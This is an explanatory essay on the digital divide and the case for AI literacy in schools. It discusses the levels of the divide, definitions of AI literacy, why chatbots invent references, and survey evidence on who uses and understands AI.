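# The Digital Divide in AI Understanding and the Case for AI Literacy in Education

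## What are the digital divide and AI literacy?

The digital divide is the gap between people who have digital technology, can use it well and benefit from it, and people who lack one or more of these. AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes needed to understand and use artificial intelligence and to judge its outputs and effects. The idea of a digital divide developed around computers and the internet in the 1990s. AI literacy became a common topic in schools only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, a type of system that produces text, images or code in response to a request, called a prompt. Many educators and governments now connect the two ideas, arguing that once nearly every pupil has access to a chatbot, the inequality that matters is in who understands it and uses it well.

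### The three levels of the digital divide

According to *The intensified digital divide* (Hendawy, 2024), researchers and politicians took up the digital divide in the late 1990s, when they worried about who had a computer and an internet connection. This gap in access is the first level of the divide. A pupil with no laptop, for example, types an essay on a phone or waits for a turn at the library while classmates write theirs at home. Governments can shrink this gap by buying equipment, and they can count what they buy.

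People with equal access to technology can still differ in how well they use it. In a study published in 2002, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai asked a few dozen internet users in New Jersey to find various things online. All of them already had access, but they differed widely in whether they could find what she asked for and how long they took. She called this gap in skill the second-level digital divide, and researchers have since extended the term to cover what people do with technology as well as how skilled they are. Counting devices can miss these differences. Two schools might each give every pupil a laptop, but one might use them only for multiple-choice maths drills while pupils at the other measure the flow of a river and chart their results.

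The third level is a gap in what people gain from using digital technology. The Dutch scholar Jan van Dijk laid much of the groundwork for this idea. He treated access as a series of steps (wanting to use a computer, owning one, having the skills and putting them to use) and asked how falling behind disadvantages people in work, schooling and public life. Later researchers treated these disadvantages as a separate level of the divide. Suppose two pupils at one school have identical laptops and spend the same number of hours online on a history project, but only one has a parent who reads the draft and asks where a claim came from. That pupil ends up with a better essay, a better grade and a better idea of how to check a claim next time.

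Gaps at this level are the hardest to demonstrate, because the pupil with the helpful parent might have done better with pencil and paper too. To attribute a gap to the technology, a researcher has to show that the technology widened it.

Authors label the levels of the digital divide differently. In *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education*, Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025) call the third level an "AI divide", which they define as covering access to AI, use of it and the ability to evaluate it. This differs from the more usual third level, unequal gains, because a student might evaluate a chatbot's answers well and still benefit little from them.

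### The knowledge gap hypothesis

In *Mass media flow and differential growth in knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) suggested one reason a technology that reaches everybody might leave people further apart. They proposed that when the flow of news on a topic increases, the more educated parts of society learn more from it. In their words, as quoted in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective* (Morisco, 2026), higher-status groups "tend to acquire this information at a faster rate than lower-status segments".

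The claim is about how fast groups gain knowledge, and it can hold even when every group gains. In an invented example, 40 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of other adults know before a health campaign that antibiotics do not cure flu. Afterwards, 80 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of other adults know it. The campaign has doubled knowledge in both groups, but it has also doubled the gap between them, from 20 percentage points to 40.

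Tichenor and colleagues drew on studies of how news spreads, trends over time, a field experiment and a newspaper strike. The strike was a useful test because, if newspapers widen the gap, it should narrow when they stop publishing. The researchers concluded only that the data were consistent with the hypothesis, and they did not regard a gap as permanent. They thought whether it closed might depend on whether publicity continued after the most active people had learned what there was to learn, giving others time to catch up. Morisco reports that critics have since faulted the theory for never defining what counts as knowledge.

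The hypothesis implies that a single AI lesson, the same for every pupil, could teach all of them something and still leave the best-prepared further ahead. If closing gaps takes persistence, a one-off assembly would be a poor way to teach AI. This reasoning is an analogy from news to classrooms, so it can suggest what researchers could look for but is not evidence of what happens in schools.

### Two definitions of AI literacy

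The definition that researchers quote most often predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define AI literacy as a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They then list seventeen competencies under five questions:

- What is AI? Four competencies, among them telling apart the technologies that use AI and those that do not.
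- What can AI do? Two competencies: knowing AI's strengths and weaknesses, and imagining its future uses.
- How does AI work? Nine competencies, which range from knowing that computers learn from data, and that people choose and tune the models, to recognising the sensors on a robot.
- How should AI be used? One competency, ethics, which takes in privacy, jobs, misinformation and bias.
- How do people perceive AI? One competency, knowing that people can program these systems.

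The definition mentions working with AI twice, while more than half of the list concerns how AI works. This is probably because of how Long and Magerko compiled the list. They found only 18 papers and 8 projects on teaching AI to people without a technical background, and supplemented these with textbooks, polls and university syllabuses, which tend to focus on mechanisms. They leave programming out. They argue that learners must be able to use a computer, but that most people who meet AI in daily life will never need to code it, and that requiring coding would shut many of them out.

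The newer definition comes from the AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the OECD published in June 2026. Its German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), defines AI literacy as the technical knowledge, lasting skills and future-oriented attitudes that people need to thrive in a world shaped by AI. AI literacy should enable pupils to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and help to shape it, while weighing its benefits, risks and ethical implications. Attitudes are the main addition to the 2020 definition. The framework also states that merely interacting with AI tools neither builds these competences nor requires them.

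The education writer Carl Hendrick criticizes this definition in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?* He asks how a teacher could teach or assess a "future-ready attitude", calls the phrase a slogan, and concludes that nothing in the definition is distinctive to AI. His criticism is hard to rebut for that one sentence, because replacing "AI" with "the internet" would change little. It is weaker against the whole framework, which lists specific things to know, such as that a system may return different outputs for the same input.

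Researchers have used the term "AI literacy" even more loosely. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies, nearly all from 2020 to mid-2024, and found that scholars had applied it both to kindergarten children playing with social robots and to computing undergraduates practising prompts. Some of the studies treat AI as a technical subject, some as a tool and some as a force in society. Gu and Ericson ask for more specific terms. The request is fair, because a parent who hears from a ministry that AI literacy has improved cannot tell what the children can now do.

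AI literacy consists mostly of understanding, use and judgement. Understanding means knowing how AI systems are made, how they produce their outputs, and how and why they fail. Use means getting good results from a tool. Judgement means deciding whether to use AI for a task at all, and whether to accept what it produces. *AI Literacy*, from the American non-profit Digital Promise, divides the field in much the same way, into Understand, Evaluate and Use.

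### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. They then train it further to respond helpfully to questions, with much of this training based on people's ratings of its answers. When a student types a prompt, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The selection is usually partly random, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers.

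This procedure does not look up facts. Probable sentences are very often true because so much of the training text is true, but a false sentence can also be probable, and it sounds just as confident. Invented academic references are a well-known example. References follow a fixed pattern of surname, year, title and journal, and a model can fill in that pattern convincingly even when the article does not exist. These inventions are usually called hallucinations. Many chatbots can now search the web and write from the pages they find, which makes invented sources rarer, but they can still misreport a real page.

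The OECD and European Union go much further, teaching that AI lacks human understanding and only simulates abilities such as critical thinking and originality. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute such claims, and statements about what AI cannot do tend to become outdated. Long and Magerko wrote in 2020 that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, a claim a teacher would need to qualify today. The explanation of invented references does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

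### Understanding, use and judgement in one example

Suppose a sixteen-year-old is writing an essay on why the Roman Republic fell and asks a chatbot for five sources.

Her understanding of AI is what she knows about the answer before she reads it. If she knows how a model generates text, she knows that a reference can look perfect but be made up, especially when the chatbot has not searched the web. She may also guess that it will tend to name the books discussed most in English writing.

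Use is how well she gets what she needs from the tool. Asking only for "sources about Rome" is a weak prompt. In a better one, she gives the essay question and her level, then asks for two ancient writers and three modern historians, with a link and a sentence on what each of them argues. If the first list leans too heavily on Julius Caesar, she says so and asks again.

Her judgement shows in what she decides. She might use the school library's catalogue instead of the chatbot, because the catalogue lists only books that exist. If she does ask the chatbot, she looks up each title, opens those she can find, and drops one that nobody seems to have written and another that turns out to be about the later Empire. The English edition of the AILit Framework, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), includes both kinds of decision, whether AI suits the task and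 whether to accept, revise or reject an output. In one of its classroom activities, beginners follow their teacher's guidance in matching tools to tasks, with AI for summarising and search engines for research. That boundary has blurred now that chatbots search the web, but it still makes sense to ask which tool fits. Rowe (2026), introducing the finished framework in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, writes that declining to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

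A student can easily have one of these abilities without the others. One who is good at prompting may get a well-formatted reading list and hand it in with two fictitious books on it. Another could explain hallucinations to the whole class and still not check the list the night before the essay is due. A third refuses to use chatbots because they "make things up", and so misses a good historian whom the chatbot would have led him to. Understanding gives a student a reason to check, but checking also takes time, will and knowledge of Roman history. A test of one ability is therefore poor evidence about the others, and a programme that improves students' prompts may not improve their judgement.

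### Learning about AI and learning with AI

Pupils learn about AI when AI is the subject of the lesson. For example, a class might sort photographs of cats and dogs, train a small program on them, and see how it classifies a fox. Learning with AI means using it to study another subject, as when a chatbot explains fractions or comments on a French composition. Gu and Ericson included only studies of learning about AI.

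Schools can teach about AI without teaching with it, and the reverse. Rowe points out that the AILit Framework includes activities that need no AI tool or even a computer, so a school with poor equipment can teach a fair amount about AI. A well-equipped school can use a chatbot in every subject and never explain what it is. Some lessons do both. In one activity suggested by the OECD and European Union, pupils compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has shown them. They practise the maths and also see that AI answers need checking.

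The distinction matters most when a school or ministry reports what it has done. Chatbot licences support learning with AI and narrow the first level of the divide, the gap in access. A school that describes them as AI literacy is making a claim about understanding and judgement that the purchase alone cannot support.

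## Why might unequal understanding of AI become a new divide in education?

A school can give every student the same chatbot and still see them get very different things out of it. Many policy bodies, researchers and teachers expect these differences to follow existing advantage, so that the students who were already ahead gain most. They want schools to prevent this by teaching AI literacy. The reasoning has five steps, though few of its supporters set out all of them:

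1. Using AI brings students real gains, in what they produce, what they learn or what they later earn.
2. How much a student gains depends on how well she understands AI and judges its output.
3. Students with existing advantages, such as educated parents or a well-funded school, tend to have more of this understanding and judgement.
4. Schools can spread understanding and judgement to the students who lack them.
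5. Schools should therefore teach them.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and the argument fails if evidence shows any of them to be false. For instance, if understanding makes no difference to what students gain, it does not matter for this argument who has it. Step 5 also needs the value judgement that schools ought to narrow gaps of this kind and that doing so is worth the lesson time. People also defend AI literacy on other grounds, which could hold even if this argument fails.

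### Who makes the argument

Policy institutes usually present the argument as a warning. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, interviewed hundreds of students, parents and educators and examined more than 400 research articles for a report on AI and children's learning. In *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a commentary introducing the report, the researchers write that privileged students may be more likely to use AI to extend their abilities, while disadvantaged students risk letting it replace their thinking. This is step 3, but the researchers infer it from "long-established patterns of technology use", meaning how students used earlier technologies.

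Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* recommends "holistic AI literacy" and new ways of funding efforts to close the "AI divide". Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report does not weigh its evidence systematically or make clear who should carry out its twelve recommendations. The figure of 400 articles is therefore little guide to how much support any single recommendation has.

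The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, a study of Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye, sums up steps 1 and 2 by saying that AI "is not skill-neutral". Its findings on teacher training are less reassuring about step 4. Türkiye has put more than 157,000 educators through its national training network and Romania has retrained nearly 83,000 in digital teaching, yet the report describes training in AI as uneven and often theoretical. Training on that scale shows that a government can reach teachers, but not that the teachers can pass on good judgement about AI.

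Du and Turner Lee (2025), in *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion*, raise a problem that comes before any of the five steps. The argument usually assumes that nearly everyone now has access. They report that a third of Americans lack basic technology skills, and argue that people who cannot use a computer or phone cannot follow a lesson on AI either. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew $2.75 billion meant for internet access, equipment and digital training, while promoting AI literacy as a national priority. Du and Turner Lee think AI literacy programmes will be futile without the basics. That may be too strong for schools, which can teach both at once, but it is a fair objection to anyone who treats the older divides as closed.

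Researchers on inequality focus more on how the divide arises. Hendawy argues that generative AI divides people who can understand, create with or control it from people who cannot, and traces this divide to unequal income and unequal access to higher education. Hendawy's remedies therefore extend beyond the classroom to economic redistribution and a universal basic income. On this account, a reader could accept steps 1 to 3 and still doubt that schools can do much by themselves.

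*Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025) reports interviews with teachers in three regions of the world, who saw lessons on generative AI as a way to offset unequal starting points. Many said their students had never come across the term "AI literacy". The interviews record what teachers hope such lessons will do, not what the lessons achieve.

An opinion article from the University at Buffalo's education school argues that AI literacy matters even for students who may want nothing to do with AI, because "we cannot effectively refuse that which we have not learned". This version of the argument needs a weaker step 1 than the others. It requires only that AI affects students and that knowledge helps them deal with it, even if AI doesn't benefit them.

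### Does AI multiply skill or replace it?

Two invented examples show how much depends on step 2. The numbers are illustrations and come from no study.

In the first illustration, a student's gain equals the quality of the tool multiplied by her skill in using it. Amira has a skill of 0.8 and Ben has 0.4, so with a tool of quality 10, Amira gains 8 points and Ben gains 4. The school then buys a tool of quality 20, and they gain 16 and 8. Both are better off, but the gap between them has doubled from 4 points to 8, even though their skills haven't changed.

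The formula also implies that, with a given tool, teaching narrows the gap only if it reduces the difference in skill, because the gap equals the tool's quality multiplied by that difference. If a course adds 0.2 to both students' skill, Amira reaches 1.0 and Ben 0.6, and with the better tool they gain 20 and 12. Both have benefited, but the gap is still 8. To bring it back to 4, the school has to halve the difference in skill, which means raising Ben's skill more than Amira's. Under this formula, step 4 requires lessons that are most effective for the students who start behind.

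Amira gained twice as much as Ben before the upgrade and still does, so the ratio between their gains is unchanged, but the difference has grown. Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on what the points are used for. If a university admits anyone above a fixed mark, extra points help whoever is just below it, and the size of the gap may not matter.

In the second illustration, the tool does the work itself. It can raise any essay worth less than 70 marks to 70, but it cannot improve a better one. Amira writes essays worth 80 by herself and Ben writes essays worth 50. With the tool, Amira still gets 80 and Ben gets 70, so the gap between them falls from 30 marks to 10. When they sit an exam without the tool, they score 80 and 50 again, and the gap is still 30.

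Assuming a ceiling of 70 also favors Amira. If the tool can write an essay worth 90, both students can hand in a 90, and the gap between their assisted marks disappears. The teacher then learns nothing about either student from the marks.

The argument for a new divide is strong if AI multiplies skill and weak if AI replaces it, at least when schools measure what students can do with the tool. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama applied the multiplier view to schools well before chatbots. In *Why Technology Alone Won't Fix Schools* (2015), he drew on projects in India, Uganda and Seattle to propose a "Law of Amplification", which holds that technology mainly magnifies the abilities and habits people already have. Children with larger vocabularies, he writes, get more out of Wikipedia.

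Toyama's remedy was more supervision by good teachers for the children who need it most, not lessons about the technology. This exposes a weak point in step 2, because the skill that AI multiplies might be vocabulary, subject knowledge or the habit of finishing one's work. A student who knows a lot of history will catch a chatbot's error about Julius Caesar whether or not she knows how a language model works. If AI multiplies general education, a course in AI literacy could do little for Ben even if the first illustration is correct.

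The replacement view gained ground with early experiments on chatbots at work. *Everyone is above average*, a 2023 post by the management professor Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, described AI as a "leveler", based on results such as an experiment in which GPT-4 cut the gap between stronger and weaker consultants from 22 per cent to 4 per cent. Mollick allowed that AI might instead be an "escalator" that lifts everyone by a similar amount once it is good enough to help the best performers, or a "kingmaker" that hugely rewards a few people with a gift for using it. These results and guesses are about workers, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

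### A model in which both happen

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) combines multiplying and replacing in one economic model. A worker improves a product in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, called her opportunity judgement, and she stops the first time she fails to spot one. Each improvement is worth M to her after subtracting the cost of her effort. V is her expected value from the whole process. With probability γ she gains M and can expect another V from the rounds that follow, so V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM/(1 − γ).

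In a made-up example, a worker with γ = 0.8 can expect 4M, and a worker with γ = 0.5 can expect only M. If a computer makes each improvement easier and raises M from 1 to 2, the first worker's expected value rises from 4 to 8 and the second's from 1 to 2, so the gap between them doubles from 3 to 6. This is the same pattern as Amira and Ben's chatbot, with judgement in place of skill.

The tool also replaces what the economists call implementation skill, the ability to do the calculations, draw the diagrams and write the sentences. People who were good at this lose part of their lead. Agrawal and colleagues therefore conclude that inequality may first fall, as better tools make skilled execution less valuable, and later rise, as differences in judgement matter more. They suggest that studies in which AI narrowed gaps between workers may reflect the early stage.

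This is the most careful case for taking the multiplier view seriously despite the early evidence, but it rests on assumptions, and one of them looks doubtful for chatbots. In the computer example, the tool leaves γ unchanged, whereas a student can ask a chatbot what is wrong with her draft and get a list of improvements. If the tool raises both workers to γ = 0.8, the gap in the example disappears. The student would still need some judgement, such as deciding to ask and recognising a bad suggestion, but the model doesn't show how much that judgement matters.

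Agrawal and colleagues also describe payoff judgement, the ability to choose the right action once one knows the situation, as a doctor chooses a treatment for a diagnosis. A tool that improves the diagnosis helps a doctor more if they know the treatments. The exception is when the tool leads people to cut their own effort so far that the results get worse, which is close to what teachers mean by over-reliance.

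### Performance with the tool and without it

In this model, a worker is better off when a tool reduces her effort. But a student also learns through her effort. The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organisation behind the PISA school tests, warns in its *Digital Education Outlook* that successfully completing a task with generative AI does not automatically lead to learning. Its *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) adds that students may get better immediate results but a less secure understanding. It also says the tools can support learning when teachers set clear goals or developers design them for education.

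The way Ben uses the chatbot could widen or narrow inequality. Suppose he spends a year handing in its 70-mark essays and, for lack of practice, his own writing slips from 50 to 45. The assisted gap is still 10 marks, but the unaided gap has grown from 30 to 35. Suppose instead that he writes his own drafts, asks the chatbot to criticise them, and improves to 60, which cuts the unaided gap to 20. A teacher who marks only homework could see a 70 from Ben in both cases.

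The choice of measure also changes what an AI literacy course should contain. If the goal is to improve Ben's performance with AI, he needs to learn to prompt, revise and check, because he will always have the tool. If the goal is to improve what he can do unaided, the most useful thing he could learn is when not to use the chatbot. Supporters of AI literacy often speak of students "benefiting from AI" without saying which goal they mean. Step 1 is much easier to defend for assisted performance than for learning.

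### Is it a new kind of inequality?

Morisco proposes that generative AI adds a "generative AI knowledge gap", a form of informational inequality that research on the knowledge gap and the digital divide misses. In the older theories, Morisco argues, someone else had already produced the information and the user had to find it. A chatbot produces the information on request, often with no identifiable source, so the user mainly has to decide whether to believe it. Some people will question an answer and compare it with other sources, and others will simply accept it.

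Morisco then assumes that more educated people are more likely to question, but acknowledges that prior knowledge and digital skills might also matter. The paper presents no data, so the proposal is a hypothesis about steps 2 and 3 and is not evidence for either.

Whether Morisco's account describes something new depends on how broadly one defines the second level of the digital divide, the gap in skill and kind of use. Hargittai's *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), the conference draft that preceded the New Jersey study, first defined it narrowly, as a gap in people's skill at finding content online. Someone who quickly found a page would have done well even if the page was false. Morisco's emphasis on evaluation adds to that definition.

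Later researchers had made the same addition long before ChatGPT. In *The GenAI divide among university students*, Beckman, Apps and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2010 that counted the critical evaluation of information among the abilities that divide users. When they set out the inequalities students may face with generative AI, they put understanding its nature, and beliefs about its appropriate uses, under the existing "capability divide" instead of adding a new level. So, as a category, Morisco's gap belongs to the second level.

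The gap in understanding AI may be harder to notice than earlier digital divides. A person who could not find a tax form online in 2001 knew she had failed and could ask for help, but a person who accepts a chatbot's false answer sees a fluent reply and no sign that anything went wrong. She would probably say, sincerely, that she is good at using AI, which makes the gap harder for her teacher to notice, as well as for researchers who rely on questionnaires. This is a difference of degree, since the web has always contained errors stated with confidence, and chatbots that link to their sources give users something to check.

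A survey by Beckman and colleagues of 194 students at an Australian university in March and April 2023 provides a little evidence on whether AI skill is separate from general digital skill. Students' ratings of their own digital literacy and AI literacy were only moderately correlated (0.35, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A group of "cautious users" rated themselves high on digital literacy but low on AI literacy, and almost none of them planned to use ChatGPT that term. This looks like a new gap opening between students who rate their digital literacy similarly.

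The gap could also be a matter of timing. The study took place a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the first item on its AI scale was "I regularly use AI technologies", so students who had not yet tried a chatbot scored low on literacy for that reason alone. Because the university had banned ChatGPT, the researchers collected no demographic data that might identify anyone. They warn that the groups repeat historical inequalities, but without that data they could not test whether more advantaged students understood AI better.

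In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) identify another inequality within the second level, a "learning divide" in how quickly people find out how useful AI is to them. They fitted a statistical model to the browsing records of thousands of people over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and estimated that people without any college education got more value from each use than others but were slower to realise it. Some people fall into what the researchers call a "belief trap", in which they try the chatbot once, get a poor answer, decide it is useless and stop, so they never have the experience that would change their minds. In simulations, training that gave people more exposure to the tool made the trap less likely.

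The value per use is inferred from people's behaviour, since nobody graded their work. Still, Ma and colleagues describe less educated people who give up on AI too soon, whereas Morisco expects less educated people to trust it too much. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, but they call for different teaching. A student in the belief trap needs encouragement and practice, while a student who believes everything a chatbot says needs to see it get something wrong.

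A study could show whether Morisco's gap is separate from the older one by matching students on how well they judge ordinary websites, then testing how well they judge chatbot answers. If large differences remained and followed family background, that would support lessons devoted to AI. If the differences mostly disappeared, schools could add chatbot answers to the source-checking lessons many already teach.

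## Who uses and understands AI, and who does not?

Step 3 of the argument is that people with existing advantages understand AI better and are better judges of its output. To test this, researchers have to separate how much people use AI, what they use it for and how well they understand it. They have good data on how much people use AI, but patchy data on what they use it for. Most researchers measure understanding only by asking people to rate their own.

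### How much people use AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 64 per cent used chatbots and 54 per cent had got help with schoolwork from one (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The survey, which also included one parent of each teenager, ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. Ipsos drew the sample from a randomly recruited panel and provides internet access to panel households without it, so the sample should represent poor families better than a survey of online volunteers would.

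Disadvantaged teenagers report getting more help from AI with schoolwork than other teenagers do, so they do not seem to be missing out on it there. Of teenagers in households earning under $30,000 a year, 20 per cent said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15 per cent in households earning from $30,000 to just under $75,000 and 7 per cent in households earning $75,000 or more. The share was 18 per cent among Black teenagers, 16 per cent among Hispanic teenagers and 6 per cent among White teenagers. Black and Hispanic families in the United States have lower incomes on average, so the differences by income and by race probably overlap.

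These figures could be good or bad news for poorer teenagers. A pupil whose parents work evenings, or never studied chemistry, may ask a chatbot the questions that a richer classmate asks a parent or a paid tutor. Another pupil may have the chatbot do the work and lose the practice. Pew's phrase "with the help of" covers both uses, and the tasks the teenagers named don't distinguish them either. Of the teenagers, 48 per cent had used a chatbot to research a topic, 43 per cent to solve a maths problem and 35 per cent to edit something they had written. A student who uses a chatbot for editing still writes the first draft, but one who uses it to solve a maths problem might do none of the work herself.

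Parents' answers instead show the familiar divide, with richer children ahead. Among parents earning $75,000 or more, 54 per cent said their teenager used chatbots, against 42 per cent of those earning less than $30,000. The richer parents were also more likely to have talked with their child about chatbots, by 56 per cent to 43. But parents are an unreliable source on their teenagers' chatbot use, since only 51 per cent of them said their teenager used chatbots, while 64 per cent of teenagers said they did.

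Among adults, AI use rises with social standing. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 English speakers in Britain and the United States and asked them to place themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. People on the bottom three steps, whom the researchers call lower class, used chatbots less often than people on the top three. The association is modest, with a Cramér's V (a measure of strength from 0 to 1) of about 0.18 on their figures. The researchers call it strong because the p-value is tiny, but a tiny p-value means only that chance is an unlikely explanation.

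Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) found similar divisions in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults conducted between May and August 2025. Based on the counts they report, 85 per cent of graduates had used a chatbot in the past year, against 71 per cent of non-graduates, and 92 per cent of people aged 18 to 34, against 61 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Education, age, higher income and experience with older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants, each still predicted use when the researchers controlled for the others. The respondents were volunteers and 69 per cent of them were graduates, compared with about 15 per cent of the population, so overall use was certainly higher in the sample than in the population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that the gaps are probably larger among Italians in general.

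Some people who do not use chatbots have chosen not to. Of the 373 non-users in Italy, about 40 per cent did not know about chatbots or how to use them, and most of this group said that help understanding and using them might change their minds. The other 60 per cent preferred to do without chatbots or saw no use for them, and nearly a third of these said that nothing would persuade them. Counting every non-user as left behind will therefore overstate how many people a course could help.

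Disadvantaged adults tend to use AI less, but disadvantaged American teenagers tend to use it more for help with schoolwork. One likely reason is that school sets all teenagers much the same tasks, and a chatbot can help with most of them. Adults' tasks depend on their jobs, and Bassignana and colleagues note that the benefits of generative AI at work centre on middle-class occupations. For example, a warehouse worker has fewer emails to draft than a manager, regardless of how much either knows about AI.

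### What people use it for

Bassignana and colleagues also found that middle- and upper-class participants more often used chatbots for work, study and learning, and for tasks such as writing, coding and analysing data. Lower-class participants more often used them for entertainment, brainstorming, casual conversation and general knowledge questions.

The researchers then asked participants for the last ten things they had typed to a chatbot, and collected 6,482 prompts. Lower-class participants' prompts averaged 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class and 18.4 for upper-class participants. Only the difference in length between the lower and upper classes was statistically significant. Upper-class participants' words were also slightly more abstract, averaging 2.57 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), compared with 2.66 for lower-class participants.

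The evidence doesn't support reading the upper-class participants' shorter prompts as a sign of greater skill. The researchers suggest that these participants needed fewer words because they had wider vocabularies, but they found no significant difference between the classes in variety of vocabulary. Guides to prompting usually advise people to explain their situation and what they want, which makes prompts longer. By that standard, the lower-class participants may have been the better prompters. Nobody rated the answers the prompts produced, so the study shows a difference in style but not whether it puts anyone at a disadvantage.

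Expressions such as "hello" and "thank you" appeared in 6.3 per cent of lower-class prompts and 4.3 per cent of upper-class ones, a difference that the study reports is not statistically significant. This weakens one of its best-known claims, that people of lower status treat chatbots more like humans, because the abstract gives these expressions as an example.

The topics differed more clearly by class. On money, a lower-class participant asked "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while an upper-class participant asked "how long should I invest for?" Both are sensible questions about different problems. A simple program that guessed a writer's class from the words of a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class, so the wording of a prompt is only a weak sign of the writer's class.

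The participants were probably more at ease with technology than most people, because they were paid workers on Prolific, a platform for online studies. Some may have invented their prompts for the study or had a chatbot write them. They also estimated their own class, and people tend to place themselves near the middle.

In Italy, AI training mattered more than class in what people used chatbots for. Savoldi and colleagues asked users how often they turned to a chatbot for each of six purposes. People with some AI training, such as a course at work or a few online tutorials, used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and getting creative ideas. Training made no significant difference to how often they looked up information or chatted for fun. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that education can change how people use AI as well as whether they use it.

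That conclusion supports step 4 of the argument, that schools can spread understanding and judgement, but the survey was taken at a single point in time and cannot show whether people learned about AI before they began using it. Someone who already writes with a chatbot every day has a good reason to watch a tutorial about it. Savoldi and colleagues also classify looking things up as a passive, less beneficial use, though they describe this classification as exploratory. A student who asks a chatbot why the tides turn and checks the answer is not obviously using it worse than one who asks it to write an email.

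### Who understands it

The "AI literacy" section of the Pew report by McClain and colleagues covers how much teenagers had heard about chatbots and how confident they felt using them, but not how well they understood them. Nearly all had heard of chatbots, and about a quarter were extremely or very confident using them. Among Black teenagers 37 per cent were highly confident, compared with 26 per cent of Hispanic and 23 per cent of White teenagers, so again the most advantaged group did not rank highest. Practice may have made Black teenagers more confident, and it may also have made them more skilled, but the confidence figures don't show whether it improved their skill.

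Savoldi and colleagues asked people about their understanding of AI, which Bassignana and colleagues neither measured nor asked about. People rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I can recognize errors in language technologies", on a scale from −2 to +2. Chatbot users aged 18 to 34 averaged 0.36, only slightly above neutral, and those aged 65 or over averaged −0.22. Half of all users had never had any training. The oldest users also relied on chatbots more for looking up information, where an undetected error does direct harm.

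Another survey question gives a better hint of what people can do. About 40 per cent of Italian users said they had come across an error or a biased example in a chatbot's output, 24 per cent were unsure, and the rest said they had not. Chatbots make enough mistakes that a regular user who has never seen one has probably missed some. Users who had noticed errors described invented articles of Italian law and false details about Italian history.

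A study led by Sai Wang at Hong Kong Baptist University comes closest to measuring understanding. According to the summary from its publisher, Taylor & Francis, *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*, Wang and colleagues analysed answers from 10,087 American adults on a Pew panel. They distinguished awareness, or whether people recognise that something uses AI, from familiarity, or how much people think they know about AI. People with more education or income scored higher on both and used AI more, and education was more closely tied to use than income was.

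Awareness has an advantage over the other measures because researchers can check whether an answer is right. For example, a film recommendation on Netflix either comes from an AI system or it doesn't. Wang argues that awareness matters in practice because job applicants who know that an employer screens applications with AI can adapt their CVs to it, while those who don't know may lose out without finding out why. Using AI predicted awareness less strongly than feeling well informed about AI did, perhaps because familiar apps often contain AI that users aren't told about. Giving people more AI tools might therefore do little to show them where AI already affects them.

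The Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, criticizes the statistics in Wang's study. The scale for AI use ran from "less often" to "almost constantly", with no option for people who never use it, and the researchers analyzed these ranked categories with a method meant for continuous quantities. These problems weaken the study's findings about use more than its findings about awareness. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* also found greater awareness among adults with more education and income. This support is not fully independent, because Wang's data also came from Pew.

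Recognising AI in a music app is a small part of understanding it. A person could recognise every hidden use of AI in daily life and still not know that a chatbot can cite a source that does not exist.

*Bridging the knowledge gap in artificial intelligence* (2024) surveyed 965 American adults on their knowledge of AI as a scientific topic. It found that education predicted greater knowledge, as the knowledge gap hypothesis of Tichenor and colleagues predicts. People who saw more about AI on social media also knew more, but the gap between social classes was smaller only among those who thought over what they had seen. This is some reason to prefer lessons that make pupils work with the material. The survey is probably weaker evidence about who can judge a chatbot's answer.

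### Women and men

The gender gap in AI use has largely closed among American teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates and generally for the same tasks. However, 41 per cent of boys expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 30 per cent of girls.

In Savoldi and colleagues' survey of Italian adults, 87 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women had used a chatbot. The gap was wider among older adults. After adjusting for income, education and experience with similar tools, women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men to use chatbots, and women over 65 were 17 points less likely. A single survey cannot show whether younger women will keep up as they get older or whether the demands of work and caring will widen the gap.

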